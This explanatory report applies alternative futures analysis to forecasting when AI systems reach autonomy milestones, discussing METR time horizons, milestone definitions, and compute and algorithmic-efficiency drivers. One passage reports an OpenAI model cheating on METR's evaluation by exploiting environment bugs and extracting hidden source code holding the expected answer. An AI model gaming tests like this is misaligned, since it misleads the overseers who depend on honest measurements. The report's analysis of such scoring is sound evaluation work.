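# Alternative Futures Analysis for Forecasting When Machines Will Reach Given Levels of Autonomy

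## What alternative futures analysis is and what it was designed to do

Alternative futures analysis is a technique for thinking about situations too uncertain for a single prediction. Analysts identify the few forces that are most important and uncertain, then combine the ways these could develop into several distinct futures. They describe how each future could come about and watch for signs of which one is developing. Intelligence services, armed forces and companies use this technique or similar ones, mainly to avoid surprise and to test whether a plan would work under unexpected conditions.

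Intelligence analysts class alternative futures analysis as a structured analytic technique, a written procedure for laying out their reasoning so that colleagues can see and challenge it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of such techniques, opens by explaining that analysts need them because world events are complex, information about them is incomplete and ambiguous, and the human mind has limits. Analysts tend to interpret new facts through old preconceptions and to adopt the view of the people around them too early. Writing out several futures is one way to keep a group from settling on a single view too soon.

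Alternative futures analysis is only partly suited to forecasting when machines will do a given kind of work without human help. It suits the question because the answer depends on several forces at once, some of them hard to predict, and because experts disagree widely. But its developers did not design it to produce dates.

### The procedure

NATO's *AltA Handbook* (2023; "AltA" is short for alternative analysis) divides the technique into six steps and refers readers to the CIA primer for more. In its worked example, NATO planners wanted to know how well their plans for protecting allied territory would hold up, and tried alternative futures analysis instead of a conventional war game. In the scenario, a fictional country called the Bothnian Democratic Republic attacks Estonia.

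The group first sets a focal question, the single question that the exercise has to answer, and specifies its date range and user. The NATO planners asked which actions might turn a defence support operation into a mission under Article 5, the alliance's collective-defence clause. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government tells its officials to frame every later exercise with the same scoping question, which is good advice because brainstorming without one can drift off topic.

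Experts then brainstorm whatever could affect the answer. According to Stratfor's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), which describes the business version of the method, a team struggles to find new ideas after the first 70 or 80. Some of these ideas will be drivers, which are measurable forces that cause progress toward the outcome, and others are just conditions. The NATO planners' list included casualties on each side, cyberattacks on their own systems, the attacker's political stability and the flying weather.

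The group then decides by consensus which factors are both critical and uncertain. It keeps these factors, called critical uncertainties, and gives each one an axis running from a low point to a high point. For example, the axis for flying weather ran from very bad, which would affect air operations, to very good, which would not. A factor that is important but predictable, like the ageing of a population, belongs in every future, and Stratfor calls it a predetermined element. The group can drop a factor that is uncertain but makes little difference to the answer.

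NATO adds that the axes should include only things outside the user's control. For example, the number of troops to send is not an uncertainty for the commander who will decide it. By the same rule, spending on the next generation of AI models can be an axis for a ministry or an insurer but not for the company doing the spending, so two users with the same question may need different futures.

Crossing two axes gives a matrix with four quadrants, and each quadrant is the starting point for one future. The eight factors that NATO prints, which are only part of the planners' list, allow 28 pairs of axes. The planners had no time for all of them, so they discarded pairs that concerned only the alliance's own decisions and settled on two matrices. Another group following the same procedure might have kept a different two. Stratfor recommends four futures because readers offered three tend to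 pick the moderate one and forget the rest, while readers offered more than five start to confuse them.

The fifth step is to write a narrative for each quadrant that explains how the world could plausibly get there. For this step, the NATO planners brought in a wider group, which met for an hour with a facilitator and two scribes. The group started with the quadrant in which the Bothnians seize an Estonian island before NATO forces arrive and the weather is good, then discussed anti-aircraft defences on the captured ground. When discussion slowed, the facilitator added a complication, such as the Bothnians deporting Estonian civilians. Business exercises take longer. A full project of the kind Stratfor describes lasts three or four months, much of which a small core team spends on research and drafting.

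At this stage the group can also draw up signposts, or indicators. These are observable events or measurements that are more likely in some scenarios than in others, so seeing one helps the analysts judge which scenario they are in. NATO treats indicators as optional, and the write-up of the Estonian exercise mentions none.

Last, the group asks how its current plans would fare in each future. The NATO planners found that suppressing enemy air defences was critical in every future and had to come early, and that routine aircraft maintenance could become a single point of failure. They reported that the exercise took less time and fewer staff than a war game and left them with a better grasp of the situation. These benefits don't show whether the futures were accurate. The planners did not estimate how likely each of the four futures was, and they hardly needed to for this purpose, because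 a plan that collapses when maintenance slips is worth fixing even if that future is unlikely.

Yarbrough (2026), a US Army strategist writing for the Army War College in September 2026, provides an example of a finished matrix. He asked what the security relationship between the United States and Europe will be in ten years, and his two axes were American influence in Europe and European unity.

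| | Strong European unity | Weak European unity |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong US influence** | "Golden Anchor": NATO remains the main framework and its European members carry more of the load | "Cracked Compass": Washington deals closely with selected allies, and a two-tier alliance results |
| **Weak US influence** | "Confident Cousins": Europe leads its own defence, stays friendly and defers less | "Lost at Sea": the institutions survive on paper while their members drift apart |

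Yarbrough then used the matrix to assess four possible American policies. For example, if the United States concentrated its help on the most capable and most exposed allies, it would strengthen deterrence in the Baltic and the north. But it would also move the alliance toward the Cracked Compass future, because the countries that got less help might conclude that their protection had become conditional. The matrix is useful for this kind of assessment even if none of the four futures occurs exactly as described.

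### Where it came from

Most histories credit the scenario to Herman Kahn, who worked for the US military at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in the 1950s. Kahn described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them, and adopted the word "scenarios" for these stories. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and extended the approach to social forecasting and public policy. Gaston Berger was developing a similar method in France at about the same time, but his scenarios described futures worth aiming for and were meant to guide government.

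The business version owes most to Pierre Wack, who started scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. When the oil shock came two years later, much of the energy industry had plans that assumed conditions would stay the same, and other large firms became interested in scenarios. An article Wack published in 1985 contains an early two-by-two matrix. Most of the evidence that scenarios helped is anecdotal, and most of the anecdotes come from Shell, but the method still spread. In 2000 the Corporate Strategy Board, a membership body for company planners, polled its members on the tools they used to look ahead. Stratfor reports that scenario planning ranked first of eight tools among the 183 corporations that replied.

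Another of Stratfor's cases shows what the companies wanted from the method. In 1984 one of the three big Detroit carmakers commissioned a set of scenarios with fuel prices on one axis and consumer values on the other. One quadrant, with cheap fuel and fairly traditional customers, was the future the industry had planned on for decades. Scenario planners call this the "official future", which an organisation assumes without having chosen it. The other three quadrants got the company thinking harder about small cars, minivans and SUVs, without anyone having to predict the year in which fuel would become expensive.

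The method began at a military research institute, passed to an oil company, and returned to government when intelligence analysts added it to their manuals. Heuer and Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques*, a standard handbook for intelligence analysts, includes it under the name alternative futures analysis, alongside related methods such as basic scenario analysis and morphological analysis, which handles more than two drivers at a time.

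### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is one internally consistent account of how the drivers could develop and what would follow. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, by when, and with what probability. Both describe the future in some detail, but people have to judge them differently. A forecast can turn out wrong, and over many forecasts anyone can check whether the events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. A scenario doesn't have to come true to succeed, but it fails if it contradicts itself or helps none of its readers plan better.

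Practitioners usually make clear which of the two they offer. NATO states that the technique does not attempt to predict the future. Yarbrough calls his four futures reference points and expects reality to be a hybrid of them. In general usage, the word "scenario" is looser. *The Current State of Scenario Development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) catalogues scenario methods and reports that the word had come to mean any alternative future, whether or not it was told as a story. The paper accepts this broad usage, so its catalogue also includes forecasting methods. A reader who meets a "scenario" for AI therefore has to check whether its writers are saying that something could happen or that it will.

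The four quadrants of a matrix combine the extreme ends of two axes, but most of what could happen lies somewhere in the middle, so it would be a mistake to give each quadrant a 25% chance just because there are four of them. Practitioners disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities at all.

Stratfor sensibly suggests predicting whatever people can predict and using scenarios for the rest. This is probably the best argument for using the technique on timelines at all. Analysts can extrapolate some of the forces behind machine autonomy from long and fairly regular records, but other forces, such as changes in regulation, have no such records.

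### Asking for a date

In alternative futures analysis, the question is usually what the world will be like on a fixed date, which in Yarbrough's case is ten years from now. The standard procedure does not work well for questions about timelines, which are about when the world will reach a given state, such as a machine being able to do a particular kind of work unaided.

Alternative futures analysis tends to take the date of powerful AI as an input from experts rather than forecast it, as an earlier application shows. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) built a framework from 14 dimensions, including the timeline, the capability of AI systems, the speed of the transition and the degree of international competition. Experts rated the likelihood and impact of each possible condition under every dimension, and the researchers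 combined the ratings into scenarios. Treating the timeline as an input is reasonable in a study of risk, because powerful AI in a few years poses different dangers from powerful AI in several decades.

The axes are a difficulty too. An end point like "few casualties" or "strong unity" is good enough for testing a plan, since everybody in the room knows roughly what it means. No one can calculate a year from it. To get dates out of the technique, analysts have to tighten some of its steps and add one that it lacks:

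1. Define the milestone so precisely that an outsider could tell whether a machine has reached it.
2. Choose drivers that somebody measures, and put numbers on the ends of their axes.
3. Combine the drivers into a few scenarios that do not contradict themselves.
4. Derive a date, or a range of dates, from each scenario.
5. Set indicators, and decide in advance how far each would move the dates.

The fourth is the new one. The fifth turns NATO's optional extra into a requirement, because a date that nobody revises soon goes stale.

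The example used throughout is the question of when an AI system will complete, at 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person a working month. A month means 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. These hours measure the person's time, and the AI system could take far less. 80% reliability means that the system succeeds on four out of five such tasks.

Suppose a group applied the standard procedure to this question and chose as its axes the growth of computing power used for training and the pace of improvement in algorithms. It would produce four decent scenarios. The milestone comes early if both keep up their pace, late if both slow down, and somewhere in between in the other two scenarios. To replace "early" with a year, somebody has to state how long a task today's systems can manage at that reliability and how quickly that length grows in each scenario. The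 six steps don't include estimating either number.

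## Defining the autonomy milestone so that a date can be attached

To forecast when machines will be autonomous, a forecaster first has to define an autonomy milestone, a stated level of unaided performance that an outsider could check. The definition specifies which task the machine does, how often it succeeds, under what conditions it works, and what exactly has to happen by the date. This last element is easy to overlook, but a machine may be able to do the work years before regulators allow it to, and years more may pass before many people use it.

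The best-known scale of autonomy is the one for cars from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over as long as it stays within the conditions its maker designed it for, such as one part of a city in decent weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can drive wherever a person could.

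The answer to "when will cars drive themselves?" depends on which level of automation the forecaster means. Level 4 and Level 5 cars both drive without a human, and they differ only in that Level 4 cars are limited to certain conditions. Waymo reached Level 4 by 2020, when it opened driverless taxi rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area, but no car has yet reached Level 5.

The SAE levels don't measure reliability. A car's level depends on how its maker designed it to work and who is supposed to step in, not on how often it crashes, so two Level 4 cars could have very different accident records. A forecast of when a safe Level 4 car will arrive also has to specify a maximum crash rate, such as a number of crashes per million miles.

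### Capability, permission and use

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), divides the arrival of a technology into three stages. Capability is reached when a system can first do the work, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the system into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are dating different stages.

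The gaps between stages vary a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first firms adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. One technology's delay is a poor guide to another's, so it is safer to forecast each stage separately.

For some machines, a forecast needs a separate date for permission, between those for capability and deployment. A robotaxi company in California must get permits from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides, however well its cars drive. Software has fewer licensing rules, but a developer can still hold a system back. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. A model like that should count in a forecast of what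 AI can do, but not in one of what customers can buy.

Wording can move a forecast by decades even within one stage. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap seems to come mostly from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because it also requires economic deployment, but that is probably a misreading, since respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases.

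The running example is about capability, not about when firms will hand month-long software tasks over to AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For software, the most useful definition comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human would take to do it.

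METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the figure. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs each AI system six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results.

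The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $p(t)$ is the chance of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the fall. If $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half. To find the 80% horizon, one looks for the shorter task at which the curve reaches 0.8.

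These two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.4, so each doubling in task length cut the model's odds of success by about a third. This slope is gentle, meaning the model could sometimes do long tasks but also failed many short ones.

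Opus 4.5's time horizon was about five doublings short of the running example's 167 hours at a 50% success rate, and eight and a half short at 80%. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring 80% instead of 50% makes the date more than a year later.

Forecasters can't add a fixed delay to the 50% date, either. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. METR finds the two trends very similar over a longer period, so the difference between these two models may just be noise. But a forecaster who needs 80% reliability should track the 80% figures.

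### What else moves the number

A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and a late-2023 version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the data are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for a month-long milestone.

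The horizon also depends on whose times are used and whether those people had AI help. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the approach to a different benchmark, uses a median AI researcher working without AI as its standard. METR let people use AI on some of its machine-learning tasks. People finish sooner with AI help, so the same task counts as shorter and an AI system gets a lower horizon for the same performance.

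A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that lets it act and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness, as Live Science reports. Both scores are valid, so a milestone of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would be ambiguous unless its definition specified the harness.

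The widest spread comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, and Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. A working month lies between the last two figures, so the same runs could put Sol well short of a month or well past it. If time horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about a year and a half.

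Cheating should count as failure for a milestone about unaided work, because an employer who asked for a working program would not accept one that passed the tests without working. This rule may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut but could have done the task honestly.

### When the tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. Sixteen hours is less than a tenth of a working month, so the suite could not have shown whether any system had reached the milestone in the running example.

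METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is roughly 40 hours, or two doublings short of a month of work. The 80% horizon is probably much further from a month. Because the figure is second-hand, it is useful for orientation but not for deciding whether a milestone has been reached.

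The update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

That result bears on Witkin's older objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that the horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The objection rests partly on how much the tasks differ from real ones. All of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with anyone else, and few punish mistakes. METR largely accepts this description. It says its human times are comparable to those of a new hire or contractor, not someone who already knows the project, and that AI agents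 do markedly worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Company data suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter on companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Drawing METR's curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with roughly a week on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

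The famous charts measure something narrower than many readers assume, which is a fairer criticism than Naam's conclusion that they are wrong. A date for "month-long, well-specified software tasks" can be sound, as long as nobody treats it as the date for replacing software engineers.

### Definitions built on AI research

Many forecasters care most about AI systems that speed up AI research, because faster research could bring every later milestone forward. They have defined this milestone in several ways.

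The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, defined two milestones for a set of AI scenarios. Its "economically useful agents" can reliably plan and carry out clearly bounded tasks of more than five steps, of the kind common in low-to-average-paying jobs, and they perform at roughly human level on all relevant benchmarks. This definition is precise enough to tell scenarios apart, but it sets no numerical threshold for "reliably", and two people could disagree for years about which benchmarks are relevant.

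CFG's definition of "automated AI R&D" is tighter. It requires agents to be able to speed up the entire research and development process at least threefold, whether or not any company uses them that way. This specifies which part of R&D must speed up and by how much, but it is still difficult to observe a speed-up that nobody has put into practice and to choose a baseline for it.

Anthropic defines its own milestone as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic might therefore have reached a twofold milestone already, while a threefold one is at the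 top of the estimated range.

Even that comparison is loose, because METR tracked progress on well-defined tests, while CFG's milestone covers the whole research process. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold. METR gave these polls very little weight, partly because one person working faster doesn't make the company faster by the same amount. A forecaster who overlooked this difference could take the twelvefold figure as four times the speed-up CFG's milestone requires.

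The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "automated coder" as a milestone. This is an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company, while people still decide what research to do. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, discusses a more demanding milestone from the same group, a system that can fully automate AI research, and puts the chance of it in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A reader who mistook that for a forecast of automated coders would date their arrival too late.

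OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a much less demanding milestone. OpenAI defined it as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, and announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. But in October, its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. The two claims are compatible because the intern works under human direction, so the announcement is not evidence that OpenAI has a system that works for days unaided.

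| Milestone | Task | Reliability | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 4 | All driving, within set conditions | No figure | None while driving |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Well-specified software, machine-learning and security tasks | 80% | None during the task |
| CFG's economically useful agents | Bounded tasks of more than five steps | "Reliably" | None during the task |
| CFG's automated AI R&D | The whole research process | At least a threefold speed-up | Not specified |
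| AI Futures Project's automated coder | All coding at an AI company | Matches the human coding staff | Directs the research |
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Research tasks of a few days | No figure | Directs the work |

### A written test for the running example

A forecaster should write the test for the milestone before making the forecast, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever reading of the milestone fits the forecast. The test for the running example could be written as follows.

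- Who judges? An evaluator that did not build the system, such as METR. Independence is a matter of degree here. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit its summary on Claude Opus 5.5. The evaluator should therefore have the final say on the number.
- On which tasks? Self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, at least 20 of which take a skilled person 167 hours or more. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a long task.
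- At what reliability and under what conditions? An 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours, with no human help after the instructions. The evaluator names the harness and the computing budget, and counts cheating as failure.
- By what evidence? A published estimate with its confidence interval, whose lower end is at least half the required length. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was about that tight on the revised suite. The milestone's date is the model's release date, or the date of the published result if the developer never releases the model.

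The evidence rule matters because much of the key data may stay private. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November report, so outsiders had to take much of it on trust. A milestone that depends on such data can be reached without outsiders being able to confirm it.

The test also needs a rule in case no suite has enough long tasks, which is quite likely. Having three people attempt each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and some attempts would fail. Until somebody pays for that, the forecaster should record the longest horizon that the evaluator considers reliable as a lower bound, and count the milestone as neither reached nor missed.

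If that goes on for more than a year, forecasters can switch to a cheaper test. The evaluator collects 20 finished software projects for which companies logged about a month of one person's work, gives the AI system the original instructions, and has engineers review the results without knowing who produced them. The system passes if it succeeds on at least 16. The test is coarse, because a system that succeeds on exactly 16 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Forecasters who use it should widen their date ranges.

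## Choosing and measuring the technological drivers

After defining the milestone, the forecaster has to identify the drivers of progress toward it. A brainstorm can produce dozens of candidates, from chip exports to public opinion, but people can follow only a handful through several scenarios.

### From a long list to a short one

Groups usually find the critical uncertainties on the list by scoring every candidate, say from 1 to 5, on its impact on the answer and on how uncertain its future is. They keep the candidates that score high on both counts and treat the predetermined elements as assumptions that all the scenarios share.

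A group that wants to forecast a date can replace the two scores with a single estimate of how many months the milestone would move if the candidate driver went from the low to the high end of its plausible range. The estimates will be rough, but people can debate a figure of eight months more easily than a score of 4 out of 5.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, did a formal version of this. He asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no extra chips or human researchers. He drew 200,000 combinations of six uncertain inputs and calculated how much of the uncertainty would disappear if somebody learned the true value of each one:

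$$S_i = 1 - \frac{E(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the acceleration happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the numerator is the average variance in $Y$ that remains once $x_i$ is known. The rate of efficiency progress scored 0.45, the growth of research labour scored 0.11, and none of the other four inputs scored above 0.02. These scores are specific to his question. His model holds the stock of chips fixed, so it couldn't produce a score for chip growth, which is one of the most important drivers in most forecasts of dates.

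Scoring can leave the same driver on the list under several names, so the group should check that each driver could change while the others stayed the same. The group should also check that somebody publishes a measurement of each driver. An unmeasured driver may still matter, but nobody will be able to tell which path it is on.

### How CFG cut 25 parameters to nine

CFG published an unusually full record of how it chose the parameters for its AI scenarios. Its team began with 25 that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to rewrite an international agreement. It called this test decision relevance. It then applied a test of causal independence, which removed parameters that were too far "upstream" (they matter mainly by causing something else) or "downstream" (they mostly follow from something else). Nine survived. The published lists account for 22 of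 the 25, including these:

| Parameter | Decision | CFG's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI R&D | Kept | It could let AI systems improve themselves |
| Multilateral safety agreement | Kept | It could stop individual countries or companies from pressing on regardless |
| Chip supply | Rejected as upstream | Shortages slow scaling and make automated AI R&D less likely |
| The "data wall", a shortage of good training text | Rejected as upstream | It would probably keep developers from reaching automated AI R&D |
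| Global economic crisis | Rejected as upstream | It would cut the funding for scaling |
| Job loss | Rejected as downstream | It depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are |

This selection suits policymakers, because a minister preparing for automated AI research needs to know what to do when it arrives and can leave others to study whether chips or data delayed it.

For forecasting dates, most of CFG's rejections of upstream factors are mistakes. It set aside chip supply, the data wall and an economic crisis because they affect whether AI research gets automated, but that effect also makes them useful for estimating when it will happen. Of the nine parameters CFG kept, only useful agents and automated AI R&D describe how much AI systems can do unaided, and both are milestones rather than causes. The other seven concern safety, competition and international politics. Some of these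 could still change a date; a binding treaty, for example, might cap the size of new models. CFG brought compute back when it drew numerical curves for its scenarios.

Its rejection of job loss is right for both purposes, because the jobs go after the machines can do the work.

The search for upstream causes has no natural end. Chip supply depends on factories, which depend on peace around Taiwan, and so on. A sensible place to stop is at a regularly published figure with a fairly direct link to AI progress. By that rule, the running example treats an invasion of Taiwan as an event that would push training compute onto its low path, not as a driver.

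### Training compute, and the money, chips and power behind it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as inputs to AI progress. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these inputs, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, which is narrow for this field.

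Spending and better chips explain nearly all of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5x a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x a year.

Cost is one reason to doubt that the trend can last. If costs grow 3.5x a year, a $1 billion training run today would be followed in four years by a $150 billion one. Epoch AI notes that worldwide capital spending on AI, for all purposes, is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

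Chip production is another driver. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Once their share levels off, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production does.

Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

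Data centres and their power supplies are easier to track because they are hard to hide and slow to build. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so anyone can already look up much of the capacity that will be available in 2028. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The capacity of the largest single site would therefore grow about 2.2x a year, although a company can spread a training run over several sites.

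Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, but they probably can't all continue at the current pace. The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's in mid-2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x growth a year, the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2028, but CFG, citing an Epoch AI analysis, treats that amount as the upper bound for 2030.

### Algorithmic efficiency

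Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If developers need a third as much as the year before, efficiency has grown 3x, and they can train on the same hardware as though they had three times as much of it. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the amount of physical compute multiplied by this gain.

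Estimates of the annual gain vary widely. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including a much-cited figure of 3x from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
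|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.5–64x | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1–50x | Models at the frontier on 38 benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2–50x | The article's best guess, including later stages of training |
| MIRI | 16–60x | 2–200x around a forecast of 20x | The cheapest models to reach each level of capability |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where much of the uncertainty comes from. They merged benchmark results into a single capability score $C$ for each model and related it to training compute $F$:

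$$C = k \ln F + b$$

In this equation, $k$ is the benefit from extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. This factor is very sensitive to $k$. It is 4 using the Llama 2 family alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone.

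Simpler methods, which compare models of similar ability released at different times, can give badly wrong estimates from small samples. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Annualizing the difference between those two models gives a more than 200-million-fold efficiency gain per year.

MIRI's figure of 60x a year measures progress in catching up to existing models. A developer trying to match an existing model can save a great deal of compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Distillation helps much less when a developer is trying to surpass every existing model, so 60x is probably the wrong number for a milestone no system has reached.

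There is also evidence that efficiency isn't a separate driver from compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared old and new model designs and traced 72% of the efficiency gains, measured on a log scale, to the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The benefit of the switch grew with scale. Epoch AI estimates from their results that it was about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas helping more as companies add compute. The experiments were small, though, and the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating the results across five orders of magnitude.

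Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two drivers differently. In their model, researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute in this model also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They assume that AI systems can't keep improving algorithms without more compute, which some researchers dispute.

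For forecasting a date, this dependence matters more than whether the gain is 3x or 60x. METR has already observed how fast the time horizon grows, so a higher efficiency figure attributes more of the past growth to algorithms but doesn't by itself bring the milestone closer. The dependence and the size of the gain both affect the date if compute growth slows. Suppose the horizon's growth rate is proportional to $\ln c + \ln a$, where $c$ and $a$ are the yearly growth factors of compute and efficiency, and that $c$ drops from 5 to 2.5. If efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate falls by 26% when $a$ is 3 and by 12% when $a$ is 60. If $\ln a$ falls in proportion to $\ln c$, the horizon's growth rate falls by 43% for any initial value of $a$.

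### Data and environments for long tasks

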